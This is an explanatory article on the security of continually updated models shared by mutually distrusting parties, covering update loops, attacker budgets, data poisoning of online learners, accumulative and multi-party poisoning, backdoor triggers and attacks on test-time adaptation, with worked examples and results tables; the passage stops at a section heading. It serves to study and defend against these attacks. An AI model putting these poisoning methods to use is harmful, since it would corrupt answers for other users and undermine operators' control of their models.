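# Security of continually updated models shared by parties who do not trust each other

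## What is a shared model that keeps learning, and who distrusts whom?

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit a body of data. In the textbook arrangement, training ends before anyone uses the model. The operator saves one version of the parameters (a checkpoint) and puts it into service, and the model then answers requests without learning from them. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats this as the normal condition of language models, which remain static after release and gain nothing from the tasks they are used for.

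Some models keep learning while people use them, including recommendation feeds and some spam filters and code-completion tools. A shared learner is one model that serves several parties and keeps changing in response to what they do. The parties may be users, companies or devices, and they have no reason to trust each other. Most mean no harm, but each receives answers that strangers helped shape, and it usually cannot find out who those strangers are or what they typed.

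A little notation shows where the trouble comes from. Let θ stand for the parameters now in service, Dᵢ for whatever party i has contributed since the last change, and U for the procedure that updates the model. A frozen model simply keeps θ. If every party had its own model, party i's next parameters would be U(θᵢ, Dᵢ), and bad data would hurt only the party that supplied it. A shared learner computes

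θ′ = U(θ, D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ)

and then serves θ′ to all n parties. What party 2 contributed now sits inside the parameters that answer party 1.

### The update loop

The update loop is the cycle that turns θ into θ′: serve, record, turn the records into a training signal, update, release, and serve again.

Serving means using the current checkpoint to answer the parties' requests. What the operator records depends on the service. For a chat assistant, *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) uses log entries with three parts: the user's task, with any earlier conversation needed to understand it; the assistant's response; and the user's next message. A recommender logs what it displayed and what the person did in response, and these two records arrive at different times. *Monolith* (2022) describes a recommendation system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, with a dedicated component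 that pairs user actions with the items that prompted them. Because someone may act long after seeing an item, the system stores the unmatched record on disk until the action arrives.

Records of user interactions must be converted into a training signal before the model can learn from them. This is easy for clicks and ratings, since a click can count as plus one and a thumbs-down as minus one. Free text is harder, and *Online Experiential Learning* points out that real-world interactions rarely come with a numerical reward. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares what the model originally did with what it would have done had it seen the user's follow-up message, and trains on the difference. A user who writes "no, I asked for metric units" then teaches the model something without pressing a rating button. During conversion, the operator also decides, usually by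 formula, which users' feedback to trust, although nothing in a log entry shows whether it is sincere. Even when users are honest, a single reply may not be a reliable basis for a lasting change, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* acknowledges.

The update shifts the parameters toward outputs that the signal favoured. In online learning, this happens as data arrive, one item or small batch at a time. Other operators accumulate records and train on them in bulk. Release then makes the updated model available to the parties. *Monolith* keeps one copy of the parameters for training and another for serving, and on a schedule it copies over only the entries that training has changed since the last transfer. Some operators add a release gate, a test that a new checkpoint must pass before it serves anyone.

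The next round of records comes from people reacting to the changed model. *Online Experiential Learning* relies on this, because a better model collects better experience, which improves it again. The same loop can carry a mistake into the next update, because a model that has learned a false claim will repeat it to people who don't know it is false, and some of them will rate the answer well.

Some loops learn from each query as it arrives, while others may take months. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a chat service that learns from every query. After answering, the service trains a small adapter (a set of extra parameters on top of a fixed model) on that query and uses the changed adapter for the next turn. The adapter belongs to one conversation and disappears when the conversation ends, so it is not a shared learner, but it would become one if the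 operator kept a common adapter for everybody. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports new checkpoints as often as every five hours at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Other operators may gather ratings for months before using them in their next release. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) says only that language-model providers update on user feedback "periodically", and outsiders seldom know more than that.

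### Why operators share one model anyway

The most obvious reason to share a model is that it can learn from more data than any single customer could produce. Cursor reported in September 2025 that its code-suggestion model handled over 400 million requests a day, each of which can show whether a programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion.

Pooling also lets a service adapt sooner. *WeiPS* (2020), which describes a system for large-scale online learning, says that companies including ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Weibo use the technique because users' interests shift quickly. With a shared model, what the first thousand people do with a new video informs the ranking that the next person sees. Pooling also costs less, since a separate model for each of a thousand customers means a thousand sets of parameters to train, store and test. Small per-customer adapters reduce that cost considerably,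 but each adapter learns only from its own customer's limited data.

The operator gives up the stability of a frozen model, which is worth more than it may seem. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that learning after release is limited mainly by the loss of certification, not by computing time. A fixed checkpoint accumulates a benchmark report, a red-team review (a search for failures by people playing the attacker), integration tests and perhaps an outside sign-off, each of which applies to one particular set of numbers. Once those numbers change, the documents describe a model that is no longer running. An operator that updates the model every five hours would have to redo all of these checks several times a day or decide which to skip.

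### What a party can touch

A party can act on a shared learner through requests, through feedback or labels, and through model updates. Many services expose only the first two.

Anyone who uses the service can send requests. In most designs, a request affects the parameters only after someone has reacted to the answer, but the service that Feng and colleagues examine trains the model on the text of the query alone.

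Feedback covers ratings, clicks, corrections, accepted suggestions and follow-up messages. It reaches the training signal more directly than a request does. But in the setting that Hillel and colleagues formalise, a user chooses only the prompt and the vote, and the model always writes the response. The user therefore cannot write a training example directly, and must first get the model to produce a sentence in order to reinforce it.

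Model updates are the most powerful channel. They arise mainly in federated learning, where each party keeps its own data, computes a change to the model locally, and sends that change to a server. The server combines the changes with an aggregation rule, such as a plain average. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies malicious local updates as control of the model, which it lists separately from control of training data. A party that supplies data can change the parameters only through the training procedure, whereas a party that supplies an update can send any numbers it likes, including ones that no honest dataset would have produced.

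### The attacker

The attacker here is one of the parties. It has an ordinary account or device, uses the service through the same interface as everyone else, and has no control over the operator's machines. Attackers also break into servers, change training code and bribe engineers, but those are conventional security problems that would threaten a frozen model just as much, so they are excluded here. The operator is assumed to be honest, though sometimes careless. This is a simplification, because *From Models to Services* (2026), on models that companies rent out as a service, includes among its security goals keeping customers' data hidden from the provider itself where the customer requires it.

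Such attackers differ in how much they know. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box attacks, where it knows next to nothing, and a gray range between them. An ordinary user starts near the black-box end. Feng and colleagues, for example, assume their attacker knows that the service adapts during a conversation but not how. If the operator builds on a publicly downloadable model, its attackers are well within the gray range, because they can practice on a closely related model. Practice helps because poisoned samples made for one model can remain effective on another. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) cites several studies of how attacks transfer in support of this assumption. In federated learning, the parties need a copy of the current model to compute their updates, so an attacker among them can usually read the parameters directly.

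The attacker sees its own requests, the answers, and how long each answer took, but not other parties' requests. It can keep sending requests after each release and check whether the answers change.

An attack budget is the number of accounts, data items and updates an attacker can use, and the time they have. Suppose a service lets each account rate 50 answers a day and retrains every 30 days. One person can then contribute 1,500 ratings to each retraining. With 100 Sybil accounts (accounts that pose as separate people but belong to one attacker), the same person can contribute 150,000. If the service retrains every five hours instead, a single account can contribute only about ten ratings to each round, but the attacker learns within hours whether those ratings had any effect and can adjust. It isn't obvious in general which schedule favours the attacker. Claims that an attack is "cheap"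 or "practical" are hard to assess without a stated attack budget.

### Poisoning and adversarial inputs

An attacker can poison the model or send it adversarial inputs. Poisoning means supplying data or updates so that the model learns something that serves the attacker. An adversarial input is a request crafted to cause a misprediction, or wrong output, without changing the model's parameters. NIST places poisoning in the training stage and evasion, its term for attacks with adversarial inputs, in the deployment stage.

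Timing doesn't separate poisoning from adversarial inputs in a shared learner, because training and deployment happen together. One message can fool the model today and enter tomorrow's training data. A more useful test is whether the harm would go away if the operator restored a checkpoint from before the attack. If it would, the attack was poisoning. If the same request would still fool the restored model, it was an adversarial input. Poisoning still affects everyone who uses the model after the attacker has closed its account, while an adversarial input has to be sent again each time. A backdoor requires both, because the attacker first poisons the model so that it learns a behaviour tied to a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and someone must later send a request that contains the trigger.

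Poisoning can also damage a model that keeps learning in ways that don't affect a model trained once. *Catastrophic Learning* notes that earlier work mostly describes attacks that make a model forget what it knew, and adds attacks that aim to reduce its accuracy on tasks it learns later. An operator that checks only today's tasks could miss this damage completely.

Either method can serve different ends. Harm to correctness means the model gives wrong or slanted outputs, which NIST calls an integrity violation. Harm to availability means other parties cannot get timely and reliable service, whether because poisoned data has ruined the model's overall accuracy or because computationally heavy requests have slowed it severely. Harm to confidentiality means one party's data reaches another. *From Models to Services* counts prompts, outputs and context as part of this data, along with training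 data.

Poisoning a model can threaten confidentiality as well as correctness. *Truth Serum* (2022) showed that an attacker can poison a model to read other people's data out of it. In one experiment, the training text, a standard collection called WikiText, contained a secret six-digit number. Without poisoning, an attacker who queried the finished model needed a median of 9,018 guesses to recover the number. After the attacker poisoned 64 sentences of the text, 230 guesses were enough. Operators therefore have reason to reject corrupt data to protect confidentiality, as well as to keep the model's answers accurate.

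### Processor caches and branch predictors

*Learned-Database Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines the security of learned systems, meaning software such as databases that uses a model internally to run faster or use less memory. The learned parts resemble two older components found in ordinary processors, the cache and the branch predictor. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data because a program will probably need them again soon. A branch predictor uses the outcomes of earlier if-then instructions to guess which way a program will go at the next one, so that the processor can start on the likely path early. Both adapt to the programs running on the chip, and on a rented cloud machine those programs can belong to customers who don't know each other.

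Those programs can spy on one another without reading each other's memory. The spy fills part of the cache with its own data, waits while the victim runs, and then times how long its own data take to load. Slow loads reveal which of the spy's entries the victim pushed out, and therefore roughly which addresses the victim used. This is called a timing attack because the attacker infers another party's data from how long its own requests take. Attackers can also manipulate branch predictors as well as observe them. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, train the predictor so that a victim's processor briefly executes the wrong branch and leaves traces of secret data in the cache.

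A model inside a database is in much the same position, and Schuster and colleagues conclude that data leakage is inherent in systems whose learned component several parties share. That is a strong claim, but it is hard to dispute. The component is fast because it reflects how people use the system, and sharing it would bring no gain if it reflected nothing about the other parties. This doesn't settle how much leaks, or whether anyone can extract anything useful.

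The comparison fits some shared learners better than others. When a processor guesses wrong, it discards the guess and fetches the right value, so the program's result stays correct and the visible effect is a delay. Many learned databases similarly fall back on an exact search when the model points to the wrong place. A chatbot or a recommendation feed has no exact answer to fall back on, so its mispredictions reach the user. Shared models are also harder to clean up. An operating system can flush a cache between customers' programs and lose only a little speed, but a model's parameters blend everyone's contributions. The dependable way to remove one party's influence is to return to a checkpoint from before that party joined, which also discards whatever the model has learned from everyone else since.

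## How far can one party's data steer a model that learns as it goes?

The simplest model that blends everyone's contributions is a running average. Imagine a bus app that estimates how many minutes late a route runs. Passengers send in reports, and after each one the app computes

new = 0.99 × old + 0.01 × item

so every report moves the estimate one hundredth of the way toward itself. Suppose the buses are in fact punctual and honest reports average 0, but one passenger keeps reporting that the bus was 10 minutes late.

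If this attacker supplies 1 report in 20, the average report is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the estimate settles near 0.5. More data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same. A slower update, with weights of 0.999 and 0.001, makes the estimate fluctuate less, but it still settles near 0.5.

The attacker can temporarily do far more damage by sending its reports in a burst. After 69 fake reports in a row, the old estimate has a weight of 0.99⁶⁹, or almost exactly one half, so the estimate has climbed from 0 to about 5. The next 69 honest reports bring it down to 2.5, and another 69 to 1.25. The rule discounts the burst afterwards at the same rate as it discounted the honest history during the burst. With the slower weights, the attacker would need 693 fake reports to raise the estimate to 5, and the app would then need 693 honest ones to bring it down to 2.5.

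A report that arrived s updates ago still contributes 0.01 × 0.99ˢ times its value. This shows when an attacker with a fixed budget should strike. Suppose the app receives 400 reports, 20 of them fake, and ignore the random scatter in the honest ones:

| When the 20 fake reports arrive | Error after the last report | Average error over all 400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| The first 20 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
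| Every 20th report | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| The last 20 | 1.82 | 0.05 |

An attacker who cares only about the final estimate should wait until the end, but one who wants to mislead passengers throughout should start immediately, because an early fake report distorts more estimates than a late one.

All these figures depend on capping each report at 10 minutes. If the app accepted a report of 10,000 minutes, that one report would shift the estimate by 100 minutes. Analyses of poisoning therefore usually assume a limit on the size of each contribution, which an operator can enforce by clipping (cutting larger contributions down to the limit).

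### Online gradient descent and the attacker's problem

Most models have many parameters and learn by gradient descent. A loss ℓ(w, z) measures how badly the parameters w fit an item z, and its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Online gradient descent takes a small step the other way after each item:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, zₜ)

The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the step. The bus app's running average is the special case where the loss is ½(w − z)², so the gradient is w − z, and the learning rate is 0.01.

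In the running average, a fake report adds the same amount regardless of the current estimate. In most other models, the gradient depends on the current parameters, so the same item may have a large effect today and almost none tomorrow. An attacker who knows the parameters can pick the item that does the most damage at that moment.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, wrote down the attacker's choice as an optimisation problem. Take an honest stream of T items and let the attacker alter it. The attacker wants to

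maximise f(w_T)

subject to three constraints:

- the altered stream differs from the honest one in at most K positions;
- every item stays inside a permitted range;
- the parameters w₁, …, w_T follow from the altered stream by the update rule above.

Here f measures harm, for instance the share of test items that the model gets wrong, and K is the attack budget. Wang and Chaudhuri call this the semi-online setting because only the final model counts. This setting applies to an operator that trains on a stream and then releases the result. In their fully online setting, the attacker maximises f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T), because users get answers from every version of the model. The two error columns in the bus table correspond to these two objectives.

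The problem is hard to solve exactly because changing an item changes every later value of w, and a stream of 400 items has more than 10³³ ways to choose 20 positions. Wang and Chaudhuri work backwards through the updates to compute how a small change to each item would affect the objective, then search only some of the positions. Their Incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever item would currently do the most harm. The Interval attack looks for the best block of consecutive items, while Teach-and-Reinforce makes some of its changes at the start of the stream and spreads the rest evenly.

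The experiments tested these attacks on linear classifiers, which sort items into two classes by a weighted sum of their features. The data were handwritten digits (ones and sevens from MNIST), pictures of sandals and boots, spam and legitimate email, and a synthetic set. Each stream had 400 items, and every classifier was more than 90% accurate without an attack. The attacks were compared with a simple one that flips labels and an older poisoning method that ignores the order of the data.

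The online attacks worked well on every dataset except the synthetic one, and the best of them beat both comparison methods. Incremental and Interval were strongest when only the final model counted, and Teach-and-Reinforce when every version counted. With a constant or slowly falling learning rate, the attacks on the final model mostly altered items near the end of the stream. When every version counted, the Interval attack concentrated its changes near the beginning, as the bus table would suggest, though the Incremental attack spread its changes more evenly on the image data.

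The results differed when the learning rate fell quickly, in proportion to 1/t, so that the first of 400 steps was 400 times as large as the last. The Incremental and Interval attacks then altered the early items in both settings, and all three attacks did more damage than with the other learning rates. A quickly falling rate protects a model against attackers who arrive late, but it preserves the influence of anyone who was there at the start. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no version of the model depends heavily on a few items, such as serving the average of the parameters over the most recent half of the stream. They left testing that idea to later work.

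These results are not a forecast for a public service. When Wang and Chaudhuri examined which positions the attacks chose, the budget was 40 of the 400 items (10%) for the two image tasks and 80 (20%) for the spam data. Their attacker also knows the whole stream in advance, including items that honest parties have not yet sent.

### Accumulative poisoning

An attack that lowers accuracy a little with each update gives the operator time to notice. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that avoids this gradual decline. In an accumulative phase, the attacker feeds in data that make the model fragile but leave it performing almost normally, then sends a single trigger batch that makes accuracy collapse before a monitor can react.

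A short approximation explains how this is possible. Let g be the gradient on the next training batch, and let L(θ) be the model's loss on a separate set of test data. After one step with learning rate β, that loss is roughly

L(θ − βg) ≈ L(θ) − β ∇L(θ)·g

Normally the product ∇L(θ)·g is positive and the loss falls, because a step that helps on one batch of honest data tends to help on the rest. The attacker steers θ to a point where the product is strongly negative for one chosen batch, while keeping L(θ) within a set tolerance so that accuracy monitoring does not raise an alarm. This trigger batch may be clean, correctly labelled data, because the damage comes from how the prepared model responds to it.

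The size of the effect depends greatly on what the attacker can control. In their experiments on online learning, Pang and colleagues let the attacker alter training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The model was an 18-layer neural network already trained for 40 passes through clean data. A poisoned trigger batch alone, with each pixel changed by up to a tenth of its range, lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 80.52%. After an accumulative phase, an optimised trigger lowered it from 81.16% to 70.13% in one step. Also raising momentum, a setting of the training algorithm, from 0.9 to 1.1 made the drop slightly larger, but a party that only submits data cannot change that setting.

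In these runs, the attacker controlled every image in each batch during the accumulative phase. That phase lasted two passes through the data after 40 clean ones, so the attacker supplied less than 5% of everything the model had seen. Even so, the attack would be hard for one user among thousands, who would rarely fill even one batch. Pang and colleagues also varied the share of each batch under attack. With an optimised trigger, the single-step drop was about 12 percentage points when the attacker controlled the whole batch and about 6 when it controlled 10%.

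Their most dramatic result comes from simulated federated learning, where the attacker alters model updates directly. After 1,000 poisoned steps, the CIFAR-10 model still scored 82.09%, but a single clean batch then lowered its accuracy to 27.66%. An ordinary poisoned update in the same conditions lowered accuracy only to 72.07%. The simulation gave the attacker a considerable advantage, however. When it controlled only some of the updates, it cancelled out the honest ones, which requires knowing them before sending its own.

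The same simulation shows how clipping fared. Accuracy after the trigger, with different limits on the overall size of an update, was as follows:

| Limit on update size | One strongly scaled poisoned update | Accumulative phase, then a clean batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.18% | 21.73% |
| 10 | 72.07% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.14% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.66% | 80.98% |

Clipping each update to an overall size of 1 stopped the crude attack, which needs a very large update. The accumulative attack uses smaller updates, so containing it took a limit ten times lower, and even then a stronger version left accuracy at 76.55%. On MNIST, Pang and colleagues limited the largest single entry of an update instead of its overall size. With that limit at 0.1, accuracy was 98.28% after the crude attack, but an accumulative attack with 200 steps and a trigger reduced it to 51.28%. Clipping also slows learning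 from honest data.

Anomaly detectors look for unusual training items. Pang and colleagues scored the altered CIFAR-10 images with four of them, and the images from accumulative poisoning looked less unusual than those from ordinary poisoning. The new attack is therefore harder to spot, but the scores don't show what fraction of the altered images a detector would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), a follow-up on finding such attacks, says the changes are subtle because the attack spreads its effect over many successive states of the model.

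These experiments suggest that a party that can submit only data could cause a sudden accuracy loss of several percentage points, perhaps a dozen, but they don't show that it could cause the collapse to 27.66%. A sudden loss is still a problem for any operator whose main safeguard is an accuracy graph.

### A guarantee for the attacker

Experiments like these leave open whether a cleverer learning algorithm could avoid the problem altogether. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Multi-Party Learning*, proved a result that applies to any procedure by which several parties jointly train a model. Choose a bad outcome, for example that the finished model misclassifies one particular email. Suppose that with honest data this happens with probability μ, simply because the parties sometimes draw an unlucky set of examples. If an attacker controls k of the m parties,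 there is an attack that raises the probability to at least

μ^(1 − pk/m)

The number p, between 0 and 1, limits how far a corrupted party may depart from honest behaviour. Formally, p is the maximum allowed statistical distance between the distribution of what the party sends and the distribution of what it would have sent honestly. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A party can stay within the limit by sending an honest item with probability 1 − p and an item of the attacker's choice otherwise, so when p = 1 the attacker can choose everything the party sends.

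If the bad outcome has a 1% chance without an attack (μ = 1%), 20 parties supply data (m = 20), and corrupted parties may distort everything they send (p = 1), one corrupted party raises that chance to 0.01^0.95, or about 1.3%. Ten raise it to 0.01^0.5, or 10%. If those ten may distort only half of what they send (p = 0.5), the chance is about 3.2%.

An artificial example shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose each of 20 parties independently contributes an unlucky item with probability 0.794, and the model fails only if all 20 do. The chance of failure is 0.794²⁰, or 1%. An attacker who controls one party can make sure its item is unlucky, which raises the chance to 0.794¹⁹, about 1.3%. An attacker who controls ten parties raises it to 0.794¹⁰, about 10%. No attacker could do better in this example, so no larger increase can be guaranteed in every case. An earlier version of the work,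 *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), states a larger increase, which would put the chance of failure near 6% when the attacker controls one party, but this example rules that out.

The attack uses only genuine, correctly labelled items. When a corrupted party's turn comes, the attacker draws an item that an honest party might have sent and simulates the rest of the training with made-up honest data. If the simulation ends in the bad outcome, the attacker sends the item; otherwise it draws another and tries again. The harm comes only from this selection, so a filter that checks labels, or looks for items no honest party would send, will let all of the attacker's items through.

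Several assumptions make this less threatening than it sounds. As Mahloujifar and colleagues set out the model, the attacker:

- picks its k parties at the start and cannot switch later;
- sees every item that any party has already contributed;
- can draw realistic samples of the data that the other parties will send;
- knows the fixed procedure that turns all the contributions into a model.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. If the bad outcome has a 1% chance, the attacker must simulate about 100 complete training runs, on average, to find its first item. That is feasible for a small spam filter but infeasible for a large language model, even though the attack is efficient by the proof's technical definition.

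The guaranteed increase is small when the attacker controls a tiny share of the parties. Someone with 100 accounts among a million users would raise a 1% risk to about 1.0005%. The theorem is more worrying for a handful of banks or hospitals that train a model together. The increase it guarantees is a minimum, however, and attacks that exploit a weakness in a particular learning algorithm may do much better. Operators can lower the guaranteed risk by making failures rarer when there is no attack. If μ is one in a million, one corrupted party out of 20 raises the risk to about two in a million, but ten corrupted parties raise it to one in a thousand.

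### What if the attacker knows less?

All these results assume the attacker knows things an ordinary user doesn't, some of which matter more than others. In the bus example, an attacker that doesn't know when the 400 reports end and sends its 20 at random times causes an average final error of about 0.5, instead of 1.82. But if the attacker wants to mislead passengers throughout, random timing still causes an average error of 0.38, compared with 0.49 for the best timing. Keeping the training cut-off secret therefore helps an operator that releases one finished model much more than one whose model changes with every item.

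Keeping the honest data secret can also help. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) compares an attacker who sees the honest training data before choosing its poison with one who knows only the learning algorithm and the distribution that the data come from. The paper proves that, for suitable data, the second attacker is strictly weaker against LASSO, a statistical method that picks out the few features that best predict an outcome. In the paper's experiments, the attack improved gradually as the attacker learned more of the data. On some datasets, an attacker who knew 20% of the items did little better than one who knew none.

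This is good news for services that hide users' contributions from each other, but it covers a narrow task. An attacker may also need much less knowledge to cause one specific error. For example, spammers know which message they want a filter to accept, even if they know nothing about other people's mail. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies attackers of this kind, who corrupt a limited fraction of the training data to cause an error on a particular test item. Classical learning theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the training data and the test item are independent.

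*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies a much weaker attacker. The model learns tasks one after another, and the attacker can see and poison the data for only one of them and has no access to the model. As the title suggests, the damage can still be severe. Many standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. That assumption fails when the attacker supplies most of the data for one task.

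Recent theory has mostly moved toward attackers who watch the model and adapt. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that, at each step, receives the attacker's item with a fixed probability ε and an honest item otherwise. The attacker sees every past state of the model before choosing the next item, and wants to maximise long-run average harm. One of their examples is the bus app's update rule with random noise added as a defence.

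Watching helps an attacker do more harm to a running average because Bose and colleagues measure harm by the squared distance from the truth, so an error in either direction counts. Honest reports scatter, and at any moment they may have pushed the estimate slightly too high or too low. An attacker who can see which will push the same way. Watching doesn't help an attacker who only wants to push the estimate upward, since a fake report has the same effect whenever it arrives.

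Bose and colleagues admit that such an attacker may seem unrealistic, but they assume one because they want an upper limit on damage that holds against any attacker, and because attackers can sometimes infer a model's hidden parameters from its answers. This assumption is sensible for setting a limit, but it doesn't show that a typical user could do nearly that much damage. They calculate limits only for averages and linear classifiers, and leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future work. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also assumes an attacker who knows the data and the parameters at every training step, and it keeps the order of the training items fixed.

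Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a defence can guarantee that a model eventually learns the right answer. Their models learn one task after another, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous parameters. The attacker knows the model's current state and data. They prove that no choice of penalty can guarantee success in all cases if the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks and pushes the data in a consistent direction, or if it adds directionless noise whose strength grows in step with the number of tasks. A guarantee is possible if the attacker can poison only a fixed number of tasks, however long training continues, or if it adds only directionless noise of limited strength.

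In the running average, an attacker's effect depends on the direction of the false reports and their share of the total. The effect of twenty fake reports fades, and small errors that are as often positive as negative tend to cancel out. But an attacker who indefinitely supplies 1 report in 20, always with the value 10, shifts the estimate to 0.5 and keeps it there. More honest data at the same ratio won't remove the error, and the reports alone don't show whether someone is lying or the buses have started to run late. Hu and Duan explain their impossibility result in essentially the same way, because the poison is statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change in the data.

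A model that doesn't converge on the truth can still be useful. The bus app is wrong by half a minute, which few passengers would notice. But in a model that decides whether to block a payment, a persistent error of similar size could matter a good deal to anyone whose payment scores near the threshold.

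## Can one party's requests make the model wrong for others at once?

A fake bus report harms later passengers because it stays in the estimate. In some services, a request can also spoil the answers to other requests the model is handling at the same time. This can happen with test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to the unlabelled requests it has just received before answering them.

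Operators use test-time adaptation because conditions change after training. Suppose a company trains an image classifier on clear photographs and its customers send foggy ones. Fog shifts many of the classifier's internal features in the same direction on every picture, so measuring each feature against its average over today's pictures removes much of the shift. In experiments from *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024), a frozen classifier got 43.81% of heavily corrupted pictures wrong, and a common adaptation method cut that to 19.72%.

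Many image models already contain layers that measure features against an average. These are batch-normalisation layers, and for a feature with value z they compute

z′ = γ (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the feature's mean, σ is its standard deviation (a measure of spread), and γ and β are learned parameters. An ordinary model in service uses the μ and σ recorded during training. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation recomputes both from the current batch, the group of requests processed together. Other methods also change γ and β. TENT, one of the best known, adjusts them to make the model's predictions on the batch more confident.

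Averages over small batches are noisy. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared batches of 32, 128 and 512 pictures, and the simplest method's accuracy rose with batch size in all 12 conditions. An operator whose customers each send a few pictures at a time therefore has a good reason to put different customers' pictures in the same batch.

### Ten requests in one batch

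Suppose a classifier uses a single feature and assigns class A when the normalised feature is above zero and class B otherwise. Ten requests arrive together. The feature is 1 for the victim's picture and 0 for eight others. If it is also 0 for the tenth, the mean is 0.1, so the victim's feature is above the mean and the picture gets class A. If it is 20 for the tenth, the mean is 2.1, so the victim's feature is below the mean and the same picture gets class B.

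Any value above 9 in the tenth request would have been enough. If the model had used the mean recorded in training, the tenth request could have been a million without affecting anyone else.

A real attacker has to find a picture that produces suitable feature values after passing through many layers, because it can't set those values directly. Each normalisation layer gives the attacker another chance to disturb the other requests. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that an ordinary search method can find such pictures. The method starts with some images, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the victim's answer, adjusts the pixels, and repeats.

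They tested the attack on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which are standard picture collections with added noise, blur, fog and similar defects. Every batch held 200 pictures. In each trial, they chose one victim picture and one wrong label at random, and counted the attack as successful if the model gave the victim that label. When the model only recomputed μ and σ, the success rates were:

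| Attacker's share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (5 pictures) | – | – | 80.80% |
| 5% (10 pictures) | 25.87% | 46.80% | 99.47% |
| 10% (20 pictures) | 55.47% | 93.73% | 100% |
| 20% (40 pictures) | 92.80% | 100% | – |

Five methods that also update parameters did only slightly better on ImageNet-C, where attacks using 10 malicious pictures still succeeded at least 92.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tried to make the model less accurate for everyone at once. Putting 20 malicious pictures in the batch raised the error rate on honest ImageNet-C pictures from 47.79% to 79.03%.

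These results established that the weakness exists, but the attacker knew the model's parameters just before each adaptation and could read all the other pictures in the batch, including the victim's. Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example of someone with that access, which an ordinary customer doesn't have. They suggest that later work use similar pictures from the internet in place of the victims'.

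The attacker also needs its pictures to land in the victim's batch. Suppose a service handles 1,000 pictures a second and assigns them at random to batches of 200. The attacker must send 50 pictures a second, or 5% of all traffic, to average 10 per batch. Sending that share is easy on a quiet service, but it stands out on a busy one unless the attacker spreads the requests over many Sybil accounts.

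### An attacker who cannot see the other requests

Later work gave the attacker less information. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), the attacker trains a separate model on similar data and uses it to prepare the malicious pictures, without querying the target. Su and colleagues object that this attacker still sends all its poison before honest users arrive, and they also object to the insider access Wu and colleagues give their attacker. Su and colleagues' attacker starts with the original model, which might be a public download, but never sees the updated parameters or anyone else's requests, and has to send its pictures while honest users are sending theirs.

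This attacker keeps a local copy of the model. Whenever the service answers the attacker's requests, the attacker trains the copy to give the same answers, so that it follows the real model's changes. The attacker then uses the copy to craft the next malicious pictures, keeping their internal features statistically close to those of normal pictures so that the damage carries over to other people's requests.

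Su and colleagues tried two kinds of malicious picture. One makes the model spread its prediction evenly over all the wrong classes, which produces large updates in methods such as TENT. The other makes the model confidently wrong, and gets past filters that ignore uncertain predictions. The table gives the error rate on honest users' CIFAR-10-C pictures. EATA filters requests before learning from them. CoTTA learns through a slow-moving average of the model's parameters and compares predictions on several altered copies of each picture.

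| Attack | TENT | EATA | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.72% | 18.03% | 16.46% |
| Wu and colleagues' attack, without insider access | 26.04% | 18.94% | 17.72% |
| Uncertain pictures | 73.86% | 29.73% | 17.54% |
| Confidently wrong pictures | 54.07% | 45.20% | 18.12% |

The frozen model's error rate was 43.81%. Under attack, TENT's users would have been much better off with that model, while CoTTA's users kept nearly all the benefit of adaptation. On ImageNet-C, the strongest attack raised TENT's error rate from 63.49% to 78.03%, still slightly below the frozen model's 82.08%. Even without an attacker, TENT got 60.25% of pictures wrong on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 46.23% for the frozen model.

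Keeping the updated parameters secret did little to protect TENT. An attacker with direct access to them caused an error rate of 73.62% with the uncertain pictures, no higher than the rate caused by the attacker who worked from a copy.

Su and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated the risk. That is fair for methods like CoTTA but not for TENT, which their own attack ruined. They also added defences to a TENT-like method one at a time. Ignoring uncertain requests reduced the error rate under the uncertain-picture attack from 73.86% to 35.86%. Requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each picture reduced it to 20.05%, and averaging the parameters over time reduced it to 19.76%, about the same as with no attack.

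### Replacing the mean with the median

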